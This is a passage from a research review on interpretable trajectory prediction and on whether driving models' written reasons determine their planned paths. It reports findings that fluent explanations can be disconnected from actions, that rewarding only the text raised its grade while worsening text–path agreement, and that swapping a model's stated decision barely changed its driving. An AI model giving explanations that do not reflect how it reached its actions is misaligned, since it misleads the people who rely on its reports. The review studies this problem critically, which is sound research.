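where $\hat{r}$ is the reward of the best route, $\bar{r}$ that of the route with the actual track in it, and β is 1. IGP2 multiplies each likelihood by the goal's prior probability and rescales the results to add up to one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reward is minus the travel time in seconds. Going straight on would have taken the oncoming car 8 seconds at best, and takes 10 now that it has slowed down, so the likelihood of the slowdown given that goal is $e^{-2}$, or 0.135. A car turning left has to slow down for the bend anyway, so the turn takes 11 seconds at best and 11.2 with the observed slowdown, which gives a likelihood of $e^{-0.2}$, or 0.819. If both goals were equally probable beforehand, the probability of a left turn is now 86%.

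Slowing down added two seconds to the route straight on but almost nothing to the left turn. This explanation therefore accounts exactly for the 86% and for why the model favours turning over going straight on.

The account depends on the assumption that drivers pursue one of the listed goals efficiently. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) describes this assumption of rationality as common to inverse planning, the family of methods that IGP2 belongs to. If a driver who means to go straight on slows down for a pedestrian, IGP2 would count the lost time as evidence of a turn, because it models only vehicles and does not check for collisions while inferring goals.

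Albrecht and colleagues tested IGP2 only in simulation, where the other vehicles used the same manoeuvres that IGP2 uses to interpret them. In some runs, though, a car slowed as if to exit or stop and then suddenly accelerated straight on. A version of the planner that considered only the most probable goal collided in 2 to 3% of these runs. The full version, which also considered the less probable goals, had no collisions.

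*GRIT* (Brewitt, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2021) infers goals with decision trees instead. Each tree covers one goal and one way of reaching it, and branches on features such as speed, lane, angle in the lane and distance to the vehicle in front. The likelihood starts at 0.5, and each branch the car follows multiplies it by a weight. In one example, a car is in the correct lane for going straight on (weight 1.97) but points more than 0.05 radians, about three degrees, to the left (weight 0.30), so the likelihood for that goal is 0.29. The weights come from how often cars with these features went each way, so the explanation doesn't depend on what a rational driver would do.

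Brewitt and colleagues compared GRIT and IGP2 with an LSTM on recordings from three German junctions and a roundabout, counting how often each method gave the true goal the highest probability. The LSTM was the most accurate overall. GRIT was about as accurate at two junctions and slightly worse at the other two sites. IGP2 was less accurate than both and too slow to run in real time. Depending on the site, it found no route to the true goal in 1 to 10% of samples and gave that goal a probability of zero. These scores measure only goal prediction, and a system still needs another step to turn a goal into a path.

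Another advantage of the trees is that a solver can check whether a statement about them holds for every possible input. For one junction, Brewitt and colleagues proved that the trees always give a left turn the highest probability when a car is in the left-turn lane. The equivalent statement for the straight-on lane was false. The solver found a counterexample in which a car in that lane was braking, had a speed of zero and pointed slightly to the left, and the trees gave a left turn a probability of 80%.

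Brewitt and colleagues consider this forecast reasonable. But the counterexample also includes a stationary vehicle 33 metres ahead, so the car could just as well be joining a queue. The reason behind a readable model's prediction can also be bad, though here a reader can at least find it and dispute it.

### Forces with learned strengths

Yue, Manocha and Wang (2022), in *Human Trajectory Prediction via Neural Social Physics*, keep the social force equations for pedestrians but let neural networks set some of the constants. Antonucci, Rosati Papini and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Reliable and Efficient Predictions of Human Motion*, had already built these equations into a network and called its choices explainable in physical terms. The newer model, NSP, keeps the pull towards a goal and the pushes away from neighbours and obstacles. The pull is

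$$F_{goal} = \frac{1}{\tau}\left(\frac{p^{T} - p}{\text{time left}} - v\right)$$

where *p* is her position, *v* her velocity and $p^T$ the place where she will be at the end of the forecast. Helbing and Molnár fixed τ, the time she takes to adjust, at half a second. In NSP, a network sets it afresh at every step, and another network sets the strength of each neighbour's push. A developer can read all these values.

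The end point $p^T$ is much harder to explain. It isn't known in advance, so a separately pre-trained network predicts it. Suppose a woman is walking towards a kerb at 1.4 m/s, and this network places her 4.8 metres further on after 4.8 seconds. Her desired speed is then 1.0 m/s, and with a τ of 0.5 the pull towards the goal decelerates her at 0.8 m/s². According to the equation, she slows down because her goal is near. But the network may have predicted a near goal because a car was coming, or because she was already slowing down, and the forces cannot show which.

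NSP also adds a correction from a CVAE to each predicted position. Yue and colleagues train the pull first, then the pushes and finally the correction, freezing the earlier parts each time. This prevents the correction from changing what the force constants mean during training, as it could in the choice hybrid. Training in this order may still attribute too much to the goal, because the pull is trained before the model has any term for neighbours and can absorb some of the slowing they caused.

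Across six datasets, NSP reduced errors by 5.56% to 70% compared with the best of 15 earlier deep learning methods. It also produced fewer collisions than purely neural models in crowds two to five times as dense as the test data. The accuracy figures compare whole systems, including the network that proposes the goal, so they don't measure how much the forces contributed. The resulting explanations are plausible, as Yue and colleagues say.

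The same researchers later objected that NSP left all the randomness in people's movements to the unexplained correction. *Human Trajectory Forecasting with Explainable Behavioral Uncertainty* (Yue, Manocha and Wang, 2023) introduces BNSP-SFM, which draws each force from a distribution, so a developer can see both how strongly a neighbour pushes and how uncertain that push is. A CVAE still adds whatever the forces miss. BNSP-SFM reduced errors by up to 50% compared with 11 other methods. However, the recordings don't show whether a sidestep is ordinary variation in how people avoid each other or something unknown, so the split between the two depends on the model's design and training.

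For cars, Neumeier and colleagues use simpler physics. Their network compresses a motorway scene into three numbers: the car's acceleration, how far it moves sideways, and how abruptly it does so. Fixed equations then turn these numbers into a path. The sideways error was at most about 2.85 metres in 95% of forecasts, practically the same as for an ordinary variational autoencoder with seven times as many parameters.

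The three numbers make it easy to reject impossible forecasts. Neumeier and colleagues suggest treating any sideways movement of more than about 8 metres as an error. But they evaluated only sideways motion, so their results don't show how accurate the acceleration is, which is the number that matters for a car slowing down. The equations also assume that acceleration stays constant for five seconds. If a car brakes from 12 m/s at 3 m/s², it stops after four seconds, but the equations would move it 1.5 metres backwards in the fifth. Even a correct value shows how the car is braking but not why, because the network that produced the value remains opaque.

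### Retrieving a stored path

Vivekanandan, Abouelazm and Zöllner (2026), in *Recall to Predict*, give their predictor a bank of 4,096 paths from the training data. To make a forecast, the predictor:

1. starts with six query vectors, which are the same for every scene;
2. adds information from the target's past and from the neighbours to each query;
3. retrieves the stored path that best matches each query, to serve as an anchor;
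4. refines the anchors into six forecasts, using the map, the traffic lights and the rest of the scene.

A developer can plot the six anchors before the refinement begins. Some of the paper's experiments and pictures use 32 anchors, but the forecasts were slightly worse than with six (a minADE of 0.690 m against 0.674 m). Retrieving exact paths also worked better than blending several, and exact paths are easier to interpret because a blend wouldn't correspond to any path in the bank.

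On the Argoverse 2 test set, the predictor's minADE was 0.69 m. HPTR, the transformer that Baden and colleagues started from, had 0.73 m, but three other networks had lower errors: QCNet with 0.65 m, SmartRefine with 0.63 m and DeMo with 0.61 m. The paper's conclusion that interpretability does not reduce accuracy is therefore too strong.

The stored paths also provide limited explanations, because the bank contains movements without the traffic, signals or roads that went with them. If the predictor retrieves a path that slows down and bends left, we learn that the forecast started from this shape, but not whether another driver in a similar situation turned left.

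When the predictor adds information to a query, a softmax divides the weight between the available sources. About 42% goes to the neighbours, less than 8% to the target's own past, and about 50% to a "null" entry that contributes nothing:

$$q' = q + w_{own}\,h_{own} + w_{nb}\,h_{nb}$$

Here *q* is the original query, each *h* is the information from one source, and the two weights add up to only about a half. The null entry shares the total weight with the sources of information, not with the anchors, so its 50% doesn't mean that the predictor finds no suitable path half the time or that its forecast is 50% uncertain.

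Vivekanandan and colleagues interpret the null weight as a sign that the queries ignore irrelevant background. They may be right, but the weight is weak evidence for this. If training had doubled the length of both *h* vectors and halved both weights, the queries would be the same, and the null entry would have gained a large share without the predictor ignoring any more background. They also report that the null entry consistently takes about half the weight, which looks more like a fixed scaling factor than a response to each scene.

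The 42% weight for neighbours needs similar caution. The target's own past had less than 8% of the weight, but it produced nearly all the improvement in an experiment that switched the pathways for this information on and off. With all of them off, minADE was 0.729 m. It fell to 0.669 m with only the target's own past switched on, and to 0.665 m when the neighbours were added.

The paper acknowledges that the decoder, which runs after retrieval, is a black box. It receives each anchor together with its query, so it also gets scene information that the stored path lacks, and it can move the forecast away from the anchor. Swapping one anchor for another while keeping the query fixed would show how closely the forecast follows the path that supposedly explains it.

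### Ranking candidates by traffic rules

Kohaut, Divo and colleagues (2026), in *Driving, Fast or Slow?*, leave a trained predictor as it is and only change the probabilities of its six candidates. Their system, TraCS, starts from rules in ordinary language, such as "Bike lanes are exclusively for cyclists". A language model translates them into a logic program, a second one checks the meaning, and a compiler checks the syntax. The program then computes how probable it is that each point on a candidate path obeys the rules, given some uncertainty about the map. TraCS combines these values with a geometric mean, so one serious violation lowers the score of the whole path. The new probability of a candidate is

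$$p_{new} \propto p_{network} \cdot p_{rules}^{\,w}$$

where $p_{rules}$ is its share of the rule scores and *w* is the system's trust in the rules. Suppose, with just two candidates, that the network gives them 60% and 40% and the rules give them 20% and 80%. With a *w* of 1, the products are 0.12 and 0.32, so the probabilities become 27% and 73%. With a *w* of 0, they stay at 60% and 40%.

A small network computes a trust score between 0 and 1 for each scene, but a threshold then turns it into 0 or 1, so the score can only switch the rules on or off.

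Kohaut and colleagues tested TraCS on DeMo, QCNet and a third predictor, Polaris, using the ADE of the top-rated candidate plus a penalty for giving it a low probability. These are the changes in that score, where negative numbers are improvements:

| When the rules apply | DeMo | Polaris | QCNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | +0.031 | +0.084 | +0.009 |
| When the trust network allows | −0.004 | −0.006 | −0.005 |
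| Same scenes, rule scores shuffled between scenes | +0.015 | +0.025 | +0.004 |

The improvement is tiny next to scores of about 2.1, although it is 9 to 19 times larger in the tenth of scenes where the original predictor did worst. Random scores made the forecasts worse (last row), so the content of the rules matters. But applying the rules everywhere also made the forecasts worse. The trust network learns to apply them where they reduce the forecast error, regardless of whether a law applies to the scene, and its decisions are hard to interpret.

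The rules also only loosely resemble traffic law. One limits pedestrians to 5 km/h, or 1.39 m/s, barely above the average desired speed of 1.34 m/s in Helbing and Molnár's simulations. Many people walking briskly would break it. None of the seven rules mentions stop signs, traffic lights or giving way, and the lane restrictions don't apply at intersections. For the oncoming car at the junction, the rules therefore require little more than keeping a distance from other vehicles.

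In *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions*, Remy, Chang and Leung (2026) build a model that shows how much each driver gives way. It gives each driver a weight for how heavily to penalise departures from what she wants to do, then finds the combination of departures with the lowest total penalty that avoids a collision. If two drivers have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the second does about four fifths of the adjusting. The model's one-second forecasts had an average displacement error (ADE) of 0.18 to 0.22 m, against 0.14 m for a similar network without these weights, and missed by more than a metre far more often. Remy and colleagues stress that they are not proposing a forecasting method.

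The recordings don't contain the true responsibilities, and the model assumes every driver wants to reach 10 m/s, so it could count slowing for a bend as giving way. The two versions with the lowest ADE learned to give everyone the same responsibility in every scene, so choosing by ADE would have selected a version that explained nothing.

### Four explanations of the same slowing car

Suppose all four designs predict that the oncoming car will turn left. The force model here is a hypothetical version for cars, since NSP covers only pedestrians.

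| Design | Explanation it could offer | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Goals (IGP2) | Slowing down wastes time on the way straight on but not on the way left | What is the driver trying to do? |
| Forces | The car has to lose speed to reach a point in the side road on time | What motion would take it there? |
| Stored paths | The forecast started from this left turn in the bank | Which known movement did the model begin with? |
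| Traffic rules (TraCS) | This candidate keeps a better distance from other vehicles than the rest | Which of the proposed paths obey the rules? |

All four explanations could be true at once, so agreement between them wouldn't confirm any one of them. Only IGP2 would show a developer why the network proposed a left turn at all. The other three leave that choice to a network that proposes the end point, the query or the candidates.

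Now suppose the driver is actually slowing down for a pedestrian and will then go straight. IGP2 would probably forecast the turn and give a clear but mistaken reason. The force model might forecast the braking correctly, and it is the only one of the four with a readable term for the pedestrian, which represents a push away from her. The stored-path model could retrieve a path that slows down and continues, but the path wouldn't include her. TraCS has no rule about cars and pedestrians, so she wouldn't affect its ranking.

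Traffic law makes it especially easy to confuse a reason to believe a forecast with its cause. Suppose TraCS forecasts that an oncoming driver will wait. "She has to give way before turning left" is a good reason to believe this, and most passengers would accept it. But TraCS has no such rule, so the law could not have produced the forecast. Even a rule that is in the program has no effect in scenes where *w* is 0, though a developer could still compute the rule score and present it as the reason.

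TraCS does allow an exact check of whether the rules changed a forecast, because the network's original probabilities are still available. If the probability of waiting rises from 40% to 73% when the rules are switched on, the rules caused the increase. If it was already 73% without them, the forecast is lawful, but the rules did not produce it.

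## How are models trained to state their reasons in words?

IGP2 outputs rewards and TraCS outputs probabilities, so a person has to translate them into words, as in the sentences about the slowing car at the junction. Other researchers have trained networks to output the sentence along with the trajectory. This training needs many thousands of scenes, each labeled with a reason, but the recordings don't include the drivers' reasons.

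BDD-X (Kim and colleagues, 2018) is an early dataset of driving videos with human-written explanations of what the driver did. In *Towards Safer and Understandable Driver Intention Prediction*, Karuppasamy, Gangisetty and colleagues (2025) object that these explanations are free text, so a model has no fixed, repeatable label to link to a manoeuvre. According to their comparison of datasets, BDD-X also has a camera facing the road but none facing the driver, so its explanations cannot draw on where the driver was looking.

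### Text after, beside or before the trajectory

A designer can connect a written reason to a trajectory in three ways. Let *o* be the observed scene, τ the trajectory and *R* the written reason.

- **After:** the model computes the trajectory and then writes a reason for it, $P(\tau \mid o)\,P(R \mid o, \tau)$. The text comes too late to influence the trajectory.
- **Beside:** the network turns the scene into features *h*, and two separate output modules use them, $P(\tau \mid h)\,P(R \mid h)$. Learning to write may improve the features, but the sentence about a given scene has no effect on the trajectory for that scene.
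- **Before:** the model writes the reason first and then uses it as an input, $P(R \mid o)\,P(\tau \mid o, R)$. The text can influence the trajectory, but it doesn't have to, because the scene is still available as well.

A model with any of these designs could produce the explanation "The oncoming car is still rolling, so it will probably turn." A developer can't tell from the outputs alone whether the text came before or after the trajectory, because any joint distribution of texts and trajectories can be factored in either order. The developer has to know the order of computation, or change the text and see whether the trajectory changes.

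Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, survey 130 methods for reasoning in driving models. They warn that text can look like reasoning even when a separate planner or output module produced the action. They also suggest that written reasoning may be most useful during training, and that a trained model could do without it.

### Language models that forecast other vehicles

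Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *LC-LLM*, turned the forecasting of lane changes into a writing task. Their data come from highD, a set of recordings of German motorways. A prompt describes the lanes, the target's last two seconds of motion, its speed and type, and the nearest vehicle in each of eight directions. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-13b-chat, a language model with 13 billion parameters, to continue the prompt with:

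1. notable features, such as a slower truck ahead;
2. a potential behaviour, such as changing to the left lane to overtake;
3. the intention (keep lane, change left or change right);
4. the target's position after one, two, three and four seconds.

The reasons therefore come before the forecast. When the model is used, the prompt also includes a request to explain the result, although the training answers contained no such explanations.

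LC-LLM had an F1 score of 97.1% for predicting intention, against 87.7% for a transformer and 85.9% for an LSTM. F1 combines the share of predicted manoeuvres that happened with the share of actual manoeuvres that the model predicted. Three to four seconds before a lane change, the scores were 93.0%, 79.0% and 74.0%. Two thirds of the test examples preceded a lane change, a much higher share than on a real motorway, where false alarms would be a bigger problem.

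Little of this advantage seems to come from the reasons. The full model's sideways error after four seconds was 64.4% below that of the baselines. Adding the map, the neighbours and the written reasons to a version given only the target's motion lowered the sideways error by 10.64% in total. If both percentages refer to the same measure, the language model would have had a much lower error than the baselines even without writing reasons.

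*CoT-Drive* (Liao, Kong and colleagues, 2025) feeds written descriptions of each scene into an otherwise ordinary trajectory predictor. GPT-4 Turbo first described about 12,000 scenes in four steps: the general situation, the interactions, the risk of an accident, and what the target would do next and why. A much smaller language model, Qwen 1.5, then learned to produce these descriptions from the tracks, so that a car would not need to run GPT-4 Turbo. Another network turns each description into a vector, which the predictor combines with the tracks of the target and its neighbours. Because the description already includes a forecast of the target's manoeuvre, the predictor receives that forecast along with the supposed reasons for it.

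These are the errors in metres. RMSE, the root mean square error, gives large misses more weight than ADE does.

| Dataset | Measure | CoT-Drive | Best other model in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGSIM (motorway) | RMSE | 1.53 | 1.74 |
| highD (motorway) | RMSE | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| MoCAD (urban) | RMSE | 1.50 | 1.67 |
| ApolloScape (urban) | weighted ADE | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| nuScenes | minADE, five candidates | 1.56 | 1.42 (with a map) |

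It is less clear that the predictor needs the meaning of the text. Liao and colleagues also tried GPT-Neo, an even smaller language model, which they say had difficulty producing meaningful descriptions. With GPT-Neo, the error on ApolloScape was still 1.15 m, the same as the best earlier model's. Qwen's error was higher, at 1.19 m, when it was trained on descriptions that GPT-4 Turbo wrote without the four steps.

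In one nuScenes scene, CoT-Drive correctly forecast that a car would slow down and stop. Liao and colleagues credit the language model with inferring the driver's response to a changing traffic light, although the system receives neither the state of the lights nor a map. The light is a plausible reason for the stop, but the car's past motion may have been enough to predict it.

### A planner that writes before it drives

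Vision-language-action models also write text before the trajectory, but they plan their own car's path, so they are evidence about planning rather than prediction. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes one whose main inputs are images from two front cameras and the car's own motion over the last two seconds. The model first writes a "chain of causation", which links a driving decision to its causes in one to three sentences, and then outputs a path for about the next six seconds. At a construction site, for example, it wrote that the car was "nudging to the right to avoid construction barriers".

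A separate network, the action decoder, produces the path. While the language model processes the images and writes its text, it stores vectors for both, and the decoder uses all of them. The decoder starts with random values for the car's acceleration and the curvature of its path at 64 moments. It then corrects these values, *a*, in small steps:

$$a_{t+\delta} = a_t + \delta\,v(a_t, o, R)$$

Here *v* is the correction that the decoder computes and δ is the step size. In training, the decoder learns to output the difference between the recorded values and the random starting values. If one acceleration starts at −1 m/s² and the recorded value is −3, the right correction is −2, and five steps of 0.2 bring the acceleration to −3. The decoder receives the text *R*, but it also receives the images, which might be enough on their own to produce the path.

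Training has three stages:

1. The language model learns to output recorded paths as a sequence of 128 symbols, and the decoder learns to produce the same paths as continuous values.
2. The model learns from 700,000 clips with written reasons to output the reason and then the path.
3. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers for the same scene, and training makes those with above-average rewards more probable.

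The reward in the last stage has three parts. A large reasoning model grades the text from 0 to 5, a set of rules checks whether the behaviour described in the text matches the path, and a further score favours paths that are smooth, free of collisions and close to the human driver's. These are the results for a version with half a billion parameters:

| Training | ADE | Grade for text | Match between text and path | Close encounters |
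|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two stages only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Plus reward for text | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Plus rewards for text and match | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Plus all three rewards | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

After the second stage, the text and the path often disagreed. In one scene, the text correctly described the car stopping and then accelerating, but the planned path stopped halfway and never resumed. Rewarding only the text raised its grade but made the disagreement worse. The paper warns that such training can produce "fluent but causally disconnected explanations".

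### What the written reasons added

To measure the benefit of reasons, NVIDIA fine-tuned models on the same clips with different outputs. Some produced only a path. Others first named simple actions such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and the rest first wrote full reasons. The errors are minADE over six seconds with six candidates, in metres:

| Model and test | Path only | Actions, then path | Reasons, then path |
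|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, ordinary scenes | 0.834 | 0.821 | 0.794 |
| 0.5 billion parameters, difficult scenes | 0.994 | 0.928 | 0.868 |
| 3 billion parameters, ordinary scenes, no route given | 0.976 | 0.927 | 0.908 |

Stating reasons improved the forecasts most in difficult scenes, where it reduced the error by almost 13%. Naming the actions alone gave about half of that improvement, and over 70% for the larger model, so the rest came from giving the causes.

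NVIDIA also had the model drive in 75 difficult simulated scenes. The share of scenes in which it left the road fell from 17% to 11%. The share with close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, a difference of less than one scene and well within the reported uncertainty.

In both tests, the model trained with reasons did better overall. This could be because the sentence about each scene guided the path, or because learning to write reasons improved the features the decoder uses.

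Writing out reasons also takes time. On NVIDIA's test hardware, the model took 99 milliseconds per plan when it wrote a text of 40 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 30 English words, and 29 milliseconds when it didn't. A planner that updates ten times a second has only 100 milliseconds per plan, so it has no time to write a longer reason.

NVIDIA has since released several successors. It first announced the Alpamayo family in January 2026, according to its *LLM Info*. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1.5 10B* (2026) describes the March version, which has a newer language model, accepts navigation instructions and answers users' questions. In August, NVIDIA released the weights of Alpamayo 2 Super, which is built on a 32-billion-parameter language model. In November, NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) presented Alpamayo 2 Edge, which is meant to run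 on the car's computer.

KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) reports that a camera-only model with 68 million parameters did better in NVIDIA's simulator than Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, which have about 10 billion. KE:SAI also notes that NVIDIA has released neither the training data nor the training recipe for Alpamayo 1, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison between training with and without reasons.

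### Reasons written after the event

LC-LLM learned from reasons that a program generated from driving recordings using hand-written rules. For example, the program marks the lane ahead as blocked if the next vehicle in it is slower than the one whose movement is being predicted. But its label for the behaviour also depends on what the driver did next. When a car in the middle lane is behind a slower one, the rules fit both following and overtaking on either side, so the program can choose between them only by using the recorded outcome.

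One of the supposed features, that the target is a truck, has the same problem. The rules count it as notable only in recordings where the truck moved to the right, so a truck that stays in its lane doesn't get this label. LC-LLM can therefore learn to write "it is a truck" because it predicts a move to the right, even though the text presents this as a reason for the prediction.

*Alpamayo-R1* criticises earlier datasets for a related fault. Their labellers often saw the whole clip, so some reasons mention events that had not yet happened when the driver acted. Other reasons only advise caution or mention irrelevant facts such as sunny weather. NVIDIA's own annotators follow a stricter procedure:

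1. They start from a moment when the driver made a decision, usually half a second before the car's behaviour changed.
2. They watch the two seconds before it and list everything that might matter, such as a traffic light or a pedestrian.
3. They watch the next six seconds and choose the driver's decision from fixed lists, with seven options for speed and eight for steering.
4. They write a reason that uses only causes from the earlier list, along with the route or traffic signals where these apply.

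To label many clips, NVIDIA had GPT-5 follow a similar procedure and also gave it the car's recorded path. NVIDIA considers it essential that people verify about a tenth of the data.

The procedure keeps future events out of the reasons, but it can't establish which of the listed causes the driver responded to. Annotators are instructed to prefer the most immediate cause, such as a stopped car ahead rather than the red light that stopped it. This convention makes the labels consistent, but they can still be wrong. If a car was braking ahead and a pedestrian was at the kerb, but the driver actually slowed down to read a street sign, the annotator would probably still give the braking car as the reason.

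NVIDIA's annotators also remove clips with illegal or unsafe driving. That makes sense for a planner, which should not imitate such driving, but a predictor trained on these labels would not learn the reasons behind other people's bad driving.

Perfect labels would not solve the whole problem, as the objective of the second training stage shows. Training maximises the probability of the reason and the recorded actions *a* together, which splits into two terms:

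$$\log \pi(R, a \mid o) = \log \pi(R \mid o) + \log \pi(a \mid o, R)$$

The first term rewards the model for reproducing the label's wording, and the second for driving as the human did. Neither rewards it for describing how it arrived at the actions. Predictor B, in the kerb example, could learn to write "she is slowing down for the car" whenever a pedestrian slows down. It would match every label while still not using cars in its predictions.

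Labelling may soon depend even more on models. According to the trade article *NVIDIA introduces 32-billion-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super model for level 4 robotaxi development*, Alpamayo 2 Super can generate reasoning labels, which shortens the work from months to days. NVIDIA also intends it as a teacher for smaller models. If Alpamayo 2 Super was trained on labels from a pipeline like the one above, it learned from reconstructions, and the smaller models would learn from further reconstructions that it produced.

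### Evidence from the driver's eyes

Karuppasamy and colleagues also used a recording of the driver. Their dataset, DAAD-X, has 1,568 clips of 7 to 15 seconds, with eye-tracking data showing where the driver was looking. Annotators gave each clip one of 15 gaze explanations, such as "gaze is mostly towards front right side", and one or more of 17 explanations about the road, such as "ego-vehicle is nearing the intersection", where the ego vehicle is the recording car. Ten people voted on the ambiguous cases.

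The gaze record is independent of the annotators' opinions, so it can be evidence against a reason they chose. If the chosen explanation is that the driver braked for a cyclist on the left, but the driver never looked left, the explanation is doubtful. Gaze is weaker evidence for a reason, because people look at many things that don't change what they do. The most common gaze label in DAAD-X, looking straight ahead, rules out very little. Even with gaze data, the annotators chose the explanations after watching the manoeuvre. A self-driving car will also rarely have eye-tracking data for the other drivers whose movements it has to forecast.

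DAAD-X comes with a stricter version of putting the reason before the prediction. Karuppasamy and colleagues' model first computes a value for each of the 17 road explanations. It then predicts the manoeuvre (one of seven, such as a left turn) from a weighted sum of these values:

$$\text{scene} \;\rightarrow\; 17 \text{ explanation values} \;\rightarrow\; \text{manoeuvre}$$

Alpamayo-R1's decoder and CoT-Drive's predictor can get information about the scene from sources other than the text. In this design, all information has to pass through the explanation values, so they determine the prediction. Their names may still be misleading. The values are continuous numbers that training also adjusts to predict the manoeuvre, so the value for "nearing the intersection" could carry information about something else. The fixed list also limits the possible reasons to those the researchers thought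 of.

### How researchers score the text

Most scores compare the model's text with a reference text. Older measures such as BLEU, METEOR and CIDEr mainly look for matching words and phrases, and *Alpamayo-R1* rejects them because they capture only shallow similarity. Liao and colleagues use BERTScore, which also recognises words with similar meanings. A language model turns each word into a vector φ, and the precision of a text is

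$$\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C}\,\max_{y \in D}\,\cos\bigl(\phi(x), \phi(y)\bigr)$$

where *C* contains the words of the new text and *D* those of the reference. Each word thus counts by its similarity to the closest word in the reference. Recall does the same in the other direction, and F1 combines the two.

"The car will turn because the gap is large" and "the car will wait because the gap is small" make opposite forecasts, but they would score as similar because they share most of their words. Liao and colleagues found GPT-Neo's descriptions of urban scenes lacking in meaning, yet these had an F1 of 0.87 out of 1, compared with 0.94 for Qwen's. The scores measured similarity to GPT-4 Turbo's descriptions, so even a perfect score would show only that the small model's descriptions resemble the large model's.

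Peng and colleagues checked 100 of LC-LLM's texts by hand. They deducted 10 points for every wrong, missing or added feature and 50 for a wrong behaviour, and the model scored 97.2 out of 100. They present this score as a measure of interpretability, but it again compares the texts with the output of their own labelling rules. The program that applies those rules would score 100 without forecasting anything, because it is given the recorded outcome.

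NVIDIA used language models to judge both the labels and the planner's own texts. GPT-5 assessed the labels by answering true-or-false questions about the decision, the causes and the link between them, and it agreed with human evaluators 92% of the time. For the planner's texts, the judge received a camera image, the reference reason and the new text. It did not receive the planned path or any information from inside the network, so its grade could not depend on what had produced the path. NVIDIA also used this judge for the training reward, so part of the rise from 3.1 to 4.5 may reflect what it scores highly.

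All these scores measure plausibility in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, because they compare a text with what a person, a rule or another model would have written. NVIDIA's check for consistency between text and path is more closely tied to the model's behaviour, but it tests only the stated action, not the stated cause. A text that says the car is slowing down for a pedestrian would pass even if the car is slowing down for a red light.

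## Do the stated reasons determine the trajectory?

NVIDIA's consistency check shows whether a planner's path matches its text, but not whether the text influenced the path. Researchers can test for that influence by changing the text, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the path changes.

Three research groups have run tests of this kind, all on planners, so their results are only indirect evidence about forecasts of other road users.

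### Training with and without reasons

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025) introduces DriveMind, a dataset built from about 50,000 moments in nuPlan, a collection of recorded real driving. For each moment, the model receives images from eight cameras and a short text with the car's current speed, its positions and speeds over the last three seconds, and the next point on its route. The model has to write an analysis of the scene and then the car's path for the next three seconds.

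GPT-4.1 wrote the analyses used for training, given the true positions of everything nearby and the path the human driver went on to take. It was instructed to sound predictive and never mention the future. Human reviewers checked about 5,000 samples and sent back only two. One criterion was that the reasoning fit the driver's actual path, which was easy to meet because the reasoning was written to fit that path.

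Song and colleagues then fine-tuned a vision-language model with seven billion parameters, Qwen2.5-VL, on different versions of the data. They tested it on 2,800 scenes. The closed-loop score, out of 100, comes from letting the planner drive a simulated car, and the ADE is in metres over three seconds:

| Input | Writes reasons | Closed-loop score | ADE | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | yes | 92.4 | 0.33 | 2.2% |
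| Everything | no | 92.6 | 0.33 | 2.6% |
| No images | no | 92.5 | 0.32 | 2.5% |
| No past motion | yes | 87.9 | 0.78 | 5.1% |
| No past motion or current speed | yes | 81.3 | 2.04 | 5.3% |
| Images only | yes | 79.2 | 2.26 | 6.6% |

Having the model write reasons changed neither its error nor its score. The collision rate was slightly lower with reasons, but the difference was about 11 of the 2,800 scenes and could be chance. The model without images drove as well as the model with them, even in the scenes that the researchers classed as hard. Only removing the text about the car's own motion made the driving much worse. Song and colleagues concluded that, under current training, the reasoning is a by-product of the planner and does not cause the path it chooses. They call this the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis.

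The blind planner's good scores partly reflect a weak evaluation, as Song and colleagues agree. None of the eight measures in the closed-loop score checks whether the car stops at a red light, and the other vehicles replay their recorded movements. Over three seconds, a car's momentum determines most of its path.

The experiment also did not test a model that had only images and wrote no reasons. Models that also had text about their own motion could already predict the path to within 33 centimetres, which left little for the reasons to improve. Reasons might help more when the rest of the input is less informative. That could partly explain why NVIDIA found a clear benefit from reasons over about six seconds, especially in difficult scenes.

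Song and colleagues also changed the text written by a model that had already learned to give reasons. They replaced the driving decision at the end of its analysis with an incompatible one from another scene, then let the model generate the path. The closed-loop score fell only from 92.4 to 92.2. Replacing the images with those of a contradictory scene lowered it to 92.3. The score would have fallen much further if the model had carried out thousands of wrong decisions, although an average can hide small shifts in individual paths.

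False information about the car's motion had a large effect. The researchers added a sideways velocity equal to a fraction δ of the car's speed *v* and measured how far the end of the path moved, compared with how far that velocity alone would have carried the car in the time *T*:

$$\frac{\lVert p - \tilde{p} \rVert}{\delta\, v\, T}$$

Here *p* and $\tilde{p}$ are the endpoints before and after the change. With δ at 0.1, the ratio averaged 2.17. For a car travelling at 10 m/s, the false velocity would be 1 m/s, which would account for three metres over three seconds. A ratio of 2.17 therefore means the endpoint moves 6.5 metres. Some reaction is reasonable, because a car's speed sensors are usually more reliable than a guess from its cameras, but an error twice the size of the false input is not reasonable.

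The researchers also mirrored the car's past movement, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. The predicted path then turned the wrong way, while the stated reasons still supported the correct manoeuvre. This happened in every sample from the model they inspected by hand.

Their attention measurements are less convincing. While the model wrote its path, the last layer gave 27% of its attention to the text about the car's motion and route, 19% to the reasoning and 2% to the images. Swapping the decision had almost no effect, so relying on these weights alone could overstate how much the reasoning mattered.

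### Changing the words in a trained planner

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) used text edits as their main method in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They studied four planners that other groups had built and released: AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5. They describe Song and colleagues' paper as a comparison of separately trained models, although its current version includes the swapped decisions.

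They let each planner write its reason, edited the text, and had the planner compute a path from the edited version with the same images and random seed. There were five edits:

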